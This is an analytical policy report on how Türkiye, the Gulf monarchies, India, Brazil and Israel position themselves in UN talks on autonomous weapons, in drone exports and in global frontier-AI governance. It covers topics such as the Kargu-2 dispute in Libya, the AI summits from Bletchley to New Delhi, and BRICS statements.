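Türkiye gave its fullest account of its position on the evening of 4 September 2026, a few hours before the expert group adopted its report. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. The delegate then recalled Türkiye's "consistent position" that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. Türkiye wants other governments to rule out a treaty, whereas India and Israel ask them not to assume that the talks will end in one.

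Much of the statement dealt with the word "must", which the group had used in several paragraphs, including one on legal reviews of new weapons. Türkiye reads each "must" as referring only to duties a state already has. Unlike Brazil, Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews, so on this reading the paragraph requires much less of Türkiye. Türkiye probably stays out of the treaty because the treaty can give fighters of some "national liberation" movements prisoner-of-war status. The Turkish army fought the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, from 1984 until the PKK announced in 2025 that it would disband.

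The delegate added that by accepting the text Türkiye was not acknowledging its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Customary law grows out of what governments do and what they accept as legally required, and lawyers often cite consensus documents as evidence of that acceptance. A state that objects while a rule is forming, and keeps objecting, may be exempt from it. Türkiye has therefore made it harder for a court or another government to use the September text against it. A careful legal adviser might recommend the same precaution for almost any document, so it does not show that Türkiye plans to ignore the elements, but it does make Turkish consent to them less meaningful.

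Türkiye also placed limits on what human control means. The delegate said the text does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and does not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters" that a person has authorised beforehand. The delegate gave two examples, self-protection and navigation. Navigation is uncontroversial, because a drone that loses its satellite signal can steer by camera without choosing anything to attack. But "mission parameters" could cover much more. A commander could authorise a drone to attack any armed vehicle in a given valley for the next two hours, and the drone would then decide which vehicles to hit. Türkiye did not say the text allows this, but its statement could be read that way.

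Finally, the delegate said nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research and industrial activity or require governments to share source code or training data. Companies have good reason to protect both, since competitors could copy them. However, an inspector might have to examine a drone's software to find out whether the drone can choose its own target. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Türkiye has joined, handles a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a site cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection. Negotiators could design something comparable for software, but it would be harder because the code that inspectors need to check may be the same code that companies want to protect.

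### The unexplained abstention

Türkiye has never publicly explained its 2025 abstention in the Assembly. It probably objected to the resolution's reference to future negotiations based on the elements, because it rejects the idea that the elements should lead to a binding text. That objection does not, however, explain why Türkiye also abstained in 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report. It may have had a different objection each year, but three abstentions in a row seem more likely to reflect a settled wish to keep its distance from a process led by treaty supporters.

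Türkiye, by contrast, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI and voted for it, according to the UN committee's record. It also supported all seven preambular paragraphs on which members voted separately. The resolution did not point towards a treaty.

Voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons would have hurt Türkiye diplomatically by putting it on the same side as Israel, which it has criticised harshly over the war in Gaza.

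Türkiye has previously given up a weapon under a treaty negotiated outside the convention. In 2003 it joined the ban on anti-personnel mines on the same day as Greece, its neighbour and long-standing Aegean rival, so neither had to give up its mines alone. Türkiye had already stopped exporting mines by then, but drones are one of its most successful exports, and Greece is not a comparable producer that could make a matching promise.

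### Drones for dozens of countries

Turkish defence and aerospace exports rose from about $7.2 billion in 2024 to about $10 billion in 2025, according to government figures. Baykar, a privately owned drone maker run by President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's son-in-law Selçuk Bayraktar and his brother Haluk, reported exports of $1.8 billion in 2024, a quarter of the national total. It earns about nine-tenths of its revenue abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that Türkiye had made about two-thirds of the world's armed drone sales since 2018, well ahead of China and the United States.

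Baykar's best-known product is the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that carries small guided bombs. Libya's government used it in 2020, Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces that same year, and Ukraine used it against Russia's invasion in 2022. The TB2 can take off, fly a route and land by itself, but an operator watches through its camera, picks the target and marks it with a laser. No proposal under discussion in Geneva would ban the TB2. Baykar's larger Akıncı works in much the same way.

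A treaty would threaten newer or smaller products more. Baykar is developing the Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet fighter. An enemy could jam its link to its operators mid-fight, so the temptation to let it attack on its own will be strong. STM, a company linked to the government's defence procurement agency, makes the Kargu, a small four-rotor loitering drone that explodes on its target. STM has said it sells the Kargu to more than ten countries.

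Many of Türkiye's customers are governments that the United States would not supply or that could not afford American drones. Requirements for testing and traceability would add cost and paperwork, which could make Turkish drones less attractive to them. But Türkiye also wants European buyers. Poland and Romania, both NATO members, have bought the TB2, and in 2025 Baykar formed a joint venture with the Italian arms company Leonardo. Italy's delegate welcomed the agreed elements in September and called the convention the natural forum for the subject. If European governments eventually adopted common rules, Baykar would have to follow them in its European factories and for its European customers, even if Türkiye's diplomats opposed them.

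### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya published a report that many newspapers took as the first account of an autonomous weapon attacking people. It described fighting in 2020, when Türkiye was helping the UN-recognised government in Tripoli against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys, and that the systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

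STM rejected the interpretation. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. This was hard to reconcile with STM's marketing, which had advertised both autonomous and manual modes and the use of machine learning to recognise targets. A company has reason to emphasise autonomy when selling an advanced weapon and human control when trying to avoid a scandal.

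The panel's passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose a human target by itself. The panel described no particular strike, named no victim and did not say which mode the operators had used. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, which was enough for the panel's purpose because supplying it broke the embargo. But neither wreckage alone nor an attack without a data link shows who picked the target. A person would still have chosen it if an operator locked the drone onto a truck, lost the connection and let it finish the attack, or if the drone flew to a fixed point on a map.

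The Kargu-2 may have attacked autonomously. Haftar's troops were using electronic jamming, and a drone that needs no link to an operator is most useful in those conditions. Records of the drone's settings and images of the target would probably settle the question if they still exist, but only the users or STM are likely to have them. The deleted traceability requirement was meant to resolve disputes like this.

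The group's description of an autonomous weapon partly addresses this problem. On 4 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on those two tests but had not adopted them. If the Kargu-2 can find and attack a target by itself, it would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even if its makers intended an operator to approve every strike, so Güleryüz's answer about the button would not be enough to exempt it.

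In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If they instead give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, the weapon still falls within the description. In Libya, it would therefore matter whether the operators had already spotted a convoy when they launched the drones or had sent them out to look for one. Türkiye put on record that it regards the description as provisional, so it could still argue for a narrower one in the next round of talks.

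### A NATO ally that wants its own weapons

NATO membership does not fully explain Türkiye's position, because the alliance has no common policy on an autonomous weapons treaty. Among its members, Belgium co-sponsored the November proposal for binding negotiations and the United States opposed it.

NATO members did, however, agree to six voluntary principles of responsible use, including reliability and traceability, in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy. NATO decides by consensus, so Türkiye accepted them. It is thus willing to promise its allies, without legal force, some of the qualities that the expert group removed from its text. Like its endorsement of the American declaration on military AI, this suggests that Türkiye objects to binding rules more than to the standards themselves.

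Türkiye has had reasons to avoid depending on its allies. The United States stopped arms sales to Türkiye from 1975 to 1978 after Turkish troops invaded Cyprus. It later declined to sell Türkiye armed drones, which encouraged Turkish companies to build their own. In 2019 it removed Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and in 2020 it imposed sanctions on the Turkish procurement agency. Canada stopped exporting the cameras that Baykar used on the TB2 after Azerbaijan's war with Armenia, and the Turkish company Aselsan supplied a replacement. Turkish officials could easily see a treaty with inspections or export conditions as another way for allies to restrict their industry.

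The dispute also helps explain why Türkiye is comfortable in the convention, where the consensus rule lets it refuse a text without having to win over its allies. Strategic autonomy seems to influence Türkiye's view of a treaty more than NATO does, while NATO has more influence on its voluntary promises and on where it can sell. A change in American policy would probably affect Türkiye's position less than Israel's, because Türkiye has already faced much of the penalty for defying Washington.

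### Six Gulf monarchies without a common position

The six Gulf monarchies all belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council and to the Arab Group at the UN, but they don't vote together on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Saudi Arabia was the only one of them to abstain.

| State | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Paragraphs of the military AI text, 2025 | Military ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | American aircraft and air defence; Chinese and Turkish drones |
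| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Did not vote | American aircraft and air defence; Chinese and Turkish drones |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes | American air base; Turkish base and drones |
| Kuwait | Yes | Yes | American bases; Turkish drones |
| Bahrain | Yes | Yes | American naval base |
| Oman | Yes | Yes | American and British access to ports |

The column on military AI covers the seven preambular paragraphs and the first operative paragraph that the committee voted on separately. Saudi Arabia abstained on all eight, including two that no government opposed. Iran, its regional rival, abstained on many of the same paragraphs. Saudi Arabia is unlikely to have had a separate objection to each paragraph, so its abstentions suggest a general reluctance to endorse UN language on military AI.

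The six Gulf states can vote together when the Arab Group has agreed on a position. In 2025 all six supported a resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East that Egypt proposed on behalf of the Arab League. The Arab Group also explained its position on a Japanese resolution about nuclear disarmament, and all six abstained on the same two disputed paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will does not list the group among the delegations that explained their votes on autonomous weapons that year. Without a shared position, each Gulf government decided its own vote on that issue.

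The Gulf states are also rivals. In December 2025 Saudi aircraft bombed a shipment in the Yemeni port of Mukalla that, according to Riyadh, contained Emirati weapons for southern separatists. The UAE denied that the shipment contained weapons and withdrew its remaining forces from Yemen. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the UAE had cut ties with Qatar from 2017 to 2021, when Turkish troops stationed in Qatar helped reassure its government. Quarrels like these could undermine a joint Gulf position on any sensitive weapon.

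### Silence in Geneva

Neither Türkiye nor any Gulf state spoke on 8 September 2026, when the convention's members debated the next mandate. They did not speak in the previous day's general debate either, according to the United Nations transcript. Their silence alone is weak evidence of their positions, because only 28 of the convention's 128 members spoke in the general debate, although the European Union spoke for its members. Palestine was the only Arab state to speak.

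Türkiye had put its objections on record only a few days earlier, so its silence did not mean indifference. The Gulf governments' silence is more ambiguous. Small delegations in Geneva often follow several subjects at once and speak on few of them. A government may also stay quiet because it agrees with most others, which would fit a yes vote in New York followed by silence in Geneva. The same pattern would fit a government that supports a popular, nonbinding resolution but prefers not to be asked what it would accept in a treaty.

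The November conference left the same uncertainty, since press accounts of it do not single out Türkiye or any Gulf state. In Turkish coverage, Euronews' *Rusya BM'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için müzakereyi engelliyor* (2026) reported in its headline that Russia was blocking negotiations. Haberler's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için iki yıllık hukuki metin süreci başlatıldı* (2026) described the result as a two-year process for a legal text. That is stronger than what members adopted, and Türkiye's delegate had rejected that outcome in September. Haberler also reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, thought it unfortunate that procedural difficulties had prevented the conference from carrying out the review itself.

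Türkiye gave up little by letting the mandate pass, because it is still undecided whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Gulf governments, including Saudi Arabia, found the mandate's wording tolerable but might not accept a binding protocol in 2028.

### Arms industries under construction

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among the world's larger arms importers, and both want to make more weapons themselves. The Saudi government aims to spend half of its military budget at home by 2030. The Saudi regulator put the share at 4 per cent in 2018 and about 25 per cent at the end of 2024, an average rise of about 3.5 percentage points a year. Reaching the target would take more than 4 points a year from then on.

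In July 2023 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy Akıncı drones in what Baykar called the largest export contract in Turkish history, and the two sides agreed to produce some of the equipment in the kingdom. A few years earlier, the two governments had been on very bad terms over the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. The UAE, which had backed Haftar in Libya against Türkiye's allies, also became a customer. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the UAE received 18 per cent of Türkiye's exports of major arms between 2020 and 2024, more than any other country, and Qatar received about 10 per cent.

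The UAE has a more developed industry. In 2019 it merged about 25 companies into EDGE, a state-owned group whose products include guided bombs, loitering munitions and drones. EDGE has since bought a majority stake in Milrem, an Estonian maker of robotic vehicles, and half of SIATT, a Brazilian missile company. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with Anduril, an American company that specialises in autonomous weapons, to build drones in the UAE. The Emirati government votes for resolutions on autonomous weapons while investing in companies that could make them.

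This is not necessarily a contradiction, since the resolutions do not limit any weapon and a government can want rules for a technology that it also wants to own. Established producers sometimes prefer clear rules, because new competitors find them expensive to meet. But the UAE is still a new competitor, and a strict protocol could arrive before EDGE's most autonomous products do. Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage, so its caution could reflect a wish to keep its options open until it knows what its factories will make. Industry gives both countries a reason to hesitate over binding rules, but it does not explain why they vote differently despite having similar ambitions.

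### Missiles and drones over the Gulf

Gulf governments have more recent experience of air attacks than most supporters of a treaty do. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly cut the kingdom's oil production by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, while Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. In January 2022 a Houthi attack on Abu Dhabi killed three people. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at the American air base in Qatar, and that September Israel bombed a building in Doha where Hamas leaders were meeting.

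The 2026 war was much worse. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at targets across the Gulf, including airports, energy plants and American bases. The UAE came under the heaviest fire. Its defence ministry counted more than a thousand drones in the first two weeks.

Most of these drones were probably not autonomous weapons in the sense used in Geneva. Iran's Shahed-type drones generally fly to coordinates entered before launch. They do not search for targets or choose between them, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would largely not apply to them. Iran is also not a party to the weapons convention, and the Houthis cannot join it. A new protocol would therefore give Gulf governments little protection from the weapons that have hit them.

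The war gave Gulf governments a strong reason to want more automation in their own defences. A Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, over a hundred times as much as the Shahed it shoots down, which costs perhaps $35,000. Large numbers of guns and small interceptor drones are cheaper, and Ukraine sent specialists to the Gulf during the war to share its experience with them. Sorting dozens of incoming drones at once and assigning interceptors to them requires automation, as it does in Israel. Most treaty proposals would keep such defences legal, but the Gulf states now have their own reason to insist that a treaty explicitly permit them.

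The Gulf states also have a reason to support limits on drones that could find their own targets. Small, rich countries with a few large desalination plants and oil terminals are very exposed to cheap drones of this kind, and jamming does not stop a drone that needs no signal. Limits would help the Gulf states if Iran and armed groups obeyed them, but they would not bind either.

So far the war has had no visible effect on Gulf diplomacy over autonomous weapons. Five of the six monarchies supported the Assembly's resolutions before the war, and none of them publicly led or opposed a proposal at the November conference. Over the next two years, the war is more likely to affect what they buy and how carefully they read the definition of an autonomous weapon.

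### Suppliers in Washington, Beijing and Ankara

The Gulf states buy from competing powers partly so that none of them can dictate terms. The United States provides their most important aircraft, missile defences and military bases. But for years it refused to sell them its larger armed drones, so Saudi Arabia and the UAE bought Chinese ones, including the Wing Loong. Türkiye then offered a third source of drones, which had already been used in several wars, and was willing to move some production abroad.

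This gives the Gulf states limited influence over a treaty. If they refused to buy drones that failed a test for human control, Chinese, Turkish and American companies would have a commercial reason to pass it. But Gulf governments are more likely to use their choice of suppliers to avoid restrictions, as they did when Washington refused to sell them drones. If only one supplier followed a rule, they would buy from the others.

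Each relationship also affects their diplomacy a little differently. None of the three main suppliers supported the 2025 resolution, so a Gulf government had little reason to vote yes if it wanted to please them, yet five did. Even Bahrain, which depends heavily on American protection, voted against Washington's preference. Outside pressure therefore seems to have had little effect on nonbinding votes. It would probably matter more if the text could affect weapons sales.

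### Drones in Sudan's war

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023, and both use drones. Sudan's military government accuses the UAE of arming the RSF. UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Darfur, the region where the RSF is strongest, wrote in early 2024 that accusations of Emirati deliveries through Chad were credible. In May 2025 Amnesty International reported finding Chinese-made guided bombs in Sudan, which drones such as the Wing Loong II can carry, and said the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them.

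The UAE denies supplying weapons to either side in Sudan's war and says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. Two months later the court removed the case from its list without examining whether the accusation was true. It lacked jurisdiction because the UAE had opted out of the relevant clause when it joined the Genocide Convention.

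Türkiye is similarly accused of arming the other side. The Washington Post reported in March 2025, citing leaked messages and documents, that Baykar had sold the Sudanese army drones and warheads worth about $120 million. The Turkish government has not publicly confirmed the sale and has offered to mediate between Sudan and the UAE. The UN embargo covers only Darfur, so sales to the army for use elsewhere would not necessarily break it, unlike deliveries to the RSF in Darfur.

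There is little sign that the drones in Sudan choose their own targets. The larger ones have operators, and many of the smaller ones fly to fixed coordinates, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would not have stopped them. The Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids sales when a government knows the weapons will be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, is more relevant. Türkiye and the UAE have signed it but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman have not signed.

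Sudan still matters for the design of a protocol. If the Amnesty finding is right, Chinese weapons reached the war there through a buyer that denies sending them. Autonomous weapons could spread the same way, and an armed group could use them more easily than a TB2 because they need fewer trained operators. A ban on use by member states would not bind such a group, so negotiators would also need rules on transfer and re-export. Türkiye and the UAE are among the governments whose acceptance of those rules would matter most.

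## What these states want from rules on frontier AI

Governments have spent years arguing over whether a text on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. On frontier AI, they have no text to argue over and no body that could adopt one. They discuss the subject at summits, in groups such as BRICS and, since 2026, in two new UN bodies that can study and debate it but cannot make rules. A veto is of no use in these forums, and signing a statement commits a state to very little.

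Signatures are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a treaty. Texts that a government shapes as host or chair are somewhat better evidence. Brazil had the chance to shape such texts as chair of BRICS in 2025, and India has had it as host of the February 2026 AI summit and as chair of BRICS this year.

### From catastrophic harm to access

At the first AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 governments and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Brazil, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE all signed. In Seoul six months later, ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. They had in mind models that could help armed groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. All six governments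 except Brazil signed the Seoul text.

By February 2026 the subject had changed, and the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi deals mostly with access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy use and economic growth. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety" or "risk". In the passage closest to the concerns of Bletchley, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. They also noted a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks that anyone can use. Some of this is safety work, although the declaration does not call it that, but nobody promised to continue the work on thresholds.

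| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed | No | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Israel | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Türkiye | Signed | Signed | No |
| Oman | No | No | Signed |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar | No | No | No |

Most of these governments signed a warning about catastrophe and, just over two years later, a text that contained no such warning. Because the host proposes the agenda and guests usually sign what they can accept, the difference does not show that they had all changed their minds.

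India wanted a different agenda and as many signatures as possible. The United States, China and Russia all signed the declaration in New Delhi, although the United States had refused to sign the one from the 2025 Paris summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a shift in the organising idea from safety to the spread and use of AI. It also described the American signature as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance. The declaration had 91 endorsers by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). It would probably have had far fewer if it had contained commitments.

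Türkiye's absence from the summit's published list may have more to do with its relations with India than with AI. Türkiye sided with Pakistan in the fighting of May 2025, and India then cancelled the security clearance of a Turkish company that worked at Indian airports. Pakistan is also missing, as is Azerbaijan, which backed it. But South Africa, which belongs to BRICS with India, is missing too, so a missing name is not always a protest. The absence of Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar has no obvious explanation.

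### What BRICS asked for in Rio

In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on governing AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro. Of the ten governments covered in this report, it clearly committed only Brazil, India and the UAE. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit that AI "must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, written for the Brazilian chairmanship).

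The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and developing countries to have a real say in its decisions. They supported each country's right to write its own AI rules and build its own technology. They asked for cooperation to ease access to AI and to "critical components", in practice mainly advanced chips. They also encouraged open-source development, in which a developer publishes a model for others to download, inspect and adapt.

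They acknowledged "both immediate and long-term risks", to be addressed "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", and they wanted people to keep ultimate authority over AI systems. Their examples of misuse were fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, but not biological weapons, which had worried the ministers in Seoul.

The leaders also called for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They warned that a few actors would control it, which would deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. This is a reasonable fear for a government with no frontier AI company of its own, though a safety researcher worried about losing control of such a system would find it beside the point. Even an AGI that followed instructions perfectly would be a problem for Brazil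 if only a company in California or a ministry in Beijing could give them.

The statement also has two weaknesses. It covers only non-military uses of AI, though an army and a hospital can use the same model. It also called for avoiding fragmentation of AI governance "at all costs", but seven months later India, one of the states behind it, hosted a summit outside the UN whose declaration noted at least seven new voluntary initiatives. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* seems right both to credit India with showing that middle powers can influence the AI agenda and to complain that AI governance is crowded with initiatives.

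### India's year in the chair

BRICS added little on AI in 2026. In May its foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because they were divided over the war in the Middle East, in which Iran had fired missiles and drones at the UAE, a fellow member. India published a chair's statement instead. According to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026), the ministers again stressed AI's economic promise and the need to cooperate to make AI resources more accessible. In the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), they condemned unilateral sanctions, partly for "deepening the digital divide", and wanted technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a condition that lets owners of technology refuse to share it.

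BRICS leaders agreed a declaration in New Delhi on 12 September, separate from the AI summit's declaration of the same name. Zhang's summary, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), mentions AI only for the "immense opportunities" it offers for growth and development. The text reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) repeats the familiar call for more representation of developing countries in global decisions. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reported that in October members of BRICS parliaments also endorsed fair access to AI.

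India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a little sharper. With President Xi Jinping of China in the room, he warned the leaders about the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" (Dash, 2026, *BRICS Summit 2026*). He named no country, and the phrase fits American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths about equally well.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN is the only place where these governments have had to take a position on a body for AI governance, and that body is weak. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel's forty experts review existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and report once a year. They do not test models and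 cannot require anyone to act. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the findings at the Dialogue. Like the BRICS statement, both bodies exclude military AI.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the forty members of the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States forced the vote and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated. None of India, Brazil, Türkiye, Israel and the six Gulf monarchies opposed the appointments or abstained. But 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote, and some of these ten may have been among them to avoid taking a position.

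Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes Brazil, India and all six Gulf monarchies. Its delegate regretted the vote and recalled the group's call for "comprehensive international frameworks that guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Like the Non-Aligned Movement's statements on autonomous weapons, this statement probably reflects the views of India and Brazil better than those of the UAE, which has less need of the bloc to be heard.

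Israel broke with Washington by joining an EU statement that welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect their scientific independence. In December 2025, however, it voted with the United States against all three resolutions on AI and weapons. Israel has good AI researchers and a panel that reviews research does not threaten its interests, whereas a rule on autonomous weapons could affect its army and its exports. Türkiye belongs to neither group, and nothing in its record suggests that it shares Washington's objection.

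The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially that of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Delegates asked for narrower digital divides, more technical cooperation and practical steps in place of abstract ethics, but did not negotiate limits on models. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

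China used the UN Global Dialogue to court developing countries. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The United States made a competing offer in New Delhi, where its officials presented American chips, cloud services and models as the way for partners to become "sovereign", Brookings reported. Both powers have adopted the middle powers' language of sovereignty while seeking to be their AI supplier.

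### Shared requests and different reasons

Nearly all ten governments want more access to chips and models, a voice in decisions, control over data and systems at home, and fewer foreign restrictions on what they can buy. American allies and partners share this last aim. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The caps covered all ten states, including Israel and Türkiye, a NATO ally. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but by then all ten governments had seen that an alliance with the United States does not guarantee unrestricted access to its chips.

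India dislikes export controls but wants other governments to keep sensitive technology from Pakistan. The Gulf states have accepted American security conditions in return for chips. So these states mostly object to being subject to controls themselves, as governments normally do, rather than to controls in principle.

Sovereignty covers an even wider range of aims. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions that India does not recognise. It restored the services after Nayara went to court. An Indian official could reasonably worry about what would happen if a foreign company cut off a model that ran a refinery, and not just its email. In the same month a Turkish court ordered a block on content from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced insults against President Erdoğan.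 Insulting the president is a crime in Türkiye. Both cases are about national control, but India wanted protection from a foreign company's decision, while Türkiye wanted to decide what its citizens could read.

Saudi Arabia has a more commercial idea of sovereignty. In April 2025 its regulator published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data centres in the kingdom under their own law, much like embassies. India has required payment companies since 2018 to store Indian payment data only in India. Saudi Arabia hopes to host other people's data, while India wants to keep the data of its own large population. It would be hard to write a UN rule on where data must stay that suits both.

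The sharpest difference, at least potentially, is over dangerous capabilities. Six of the ten accepted at Bletchley that catastrophic harm was possible. None of the ten has led a campaign for a binding international limit on what models may be able to do, and their reasons differ. Brazil wants rules, but ones centred on rights, work and fair competition. India fears that a limit would freeze the present ranking of countries. The UAE hopes to be among the builders, and a state-funded institute there publishes its Falcon models for anyone to download. Israel generally prefers existing law and flexible guidance. Türkiye and Saudi Arabia signed the Seoul text on thresholds but have shown little interest in it since.

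### Rules at home

Domestic law helps test these positions, because a government that wanted limits on dangerous models could start by regulating the companies that sell to its own citizens.

| State | Main AI-specific measures | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Bill 2338, passed by the Senate in 2024 | Binding if enacted |
| India | Governance guidelines (2025); labelling rules (2026) | Guidelines voluntary, labelling binding |
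| United Arab Emirates | AI charter (2024) | Voluntary |
| Saudi Arabia | Ethics principles (2023); draft data-hub law (2025) | Voluntary; draft |
| Türkiye | Short AI bill (2024) | Binding if enacted |
| Israel | Policy on regulation and ethics (2023) | Voluntary |

Brazil has gone furthest. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would ban some uses of AI, impose duties on high-risk ones and set fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk would have to test and document them and reduce foreseeable dangers before release. The Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on the bill in 2025 but missed its target of voting that year. The Senate's text would also ban autonomous weapons, but it exempts systems made and used only for national defence, so the ban would cover very little.

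Brazil's data protection authority has also used its powers. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order only after the company agreed to tell users and let them object. This makes what Brazil says internationally about data more credible than most countries' statements.

India's IT ministry published guidelines in November 2025 that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, on the view that India does not yet need a separate AI law. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines list loss of control over AI, which the New Delhi declaration left out, among the risks, and they propose an AI safety institute and a database of incidents. India's binding rules address a more immediate problem, online content. Since February 2026 platforms have had to label AI-generated images, audio and video and take down unlawful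 content within three hours of an order.

The Gulf states mostly rely on principles and strategies. The UAE, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017, adopted a charter of twelve principles in 2024, including safety and human oversight. Saudi Arabia has ethics principles and a data protection law backed by penalties. Qatar's central bank has issued binding AI rules for financial companies. None of these measures puts special duties on developers of the most capable models, and a country trying to attract those developers has a reason to regulate them lightly.

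In Türkiye, an opposition member of parliament introduced a short bill in June 2024 that borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Its top fine kept the EU's figure of 35 million but in lira instead of euros, which cut it to about one million euros. The bill stalled. Israel chose flexible guidance from sector regulators, but in September 2024 it was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, the only legally binding treaty on AI. Türkiye, a member of the Council, was not among the first signatories. The convention has no specific provisions on dangerous capabilities, and it would bind Israel only after ratification.

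Most of these governments favor voluntary principles both at home and internationally. Brazil is the exception, since its bill would set firmer rules for powerful models than any it has asked BRICS or the UN to adopt.

### The argument between access and limits

The best argument for putting access first is that a limit would fall hardest on countries that are behind. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and set the cap slightly above the largest training runs to date. American and Chinese companies would keep the models, data and experience they already have, while an Indian or Emirati laboratory would face the cap before it had trained anything near that size. The rule would apply equally to everyone and still preserve the lead of the companies that created the problem the treaty was meant to address. India already makes this complaint about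 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Delay also does more harm in poor countries. Where a rural district has an X-ray machine but no radiologist, even a flawed model that reads chest X-rays could save lives. Patients in a rich city have less to gain because radiologists can already read their X-rays. A rule that held the model back until it met the standards of a well-staffed hospital would protect the city patients at the expense of the rural ones.

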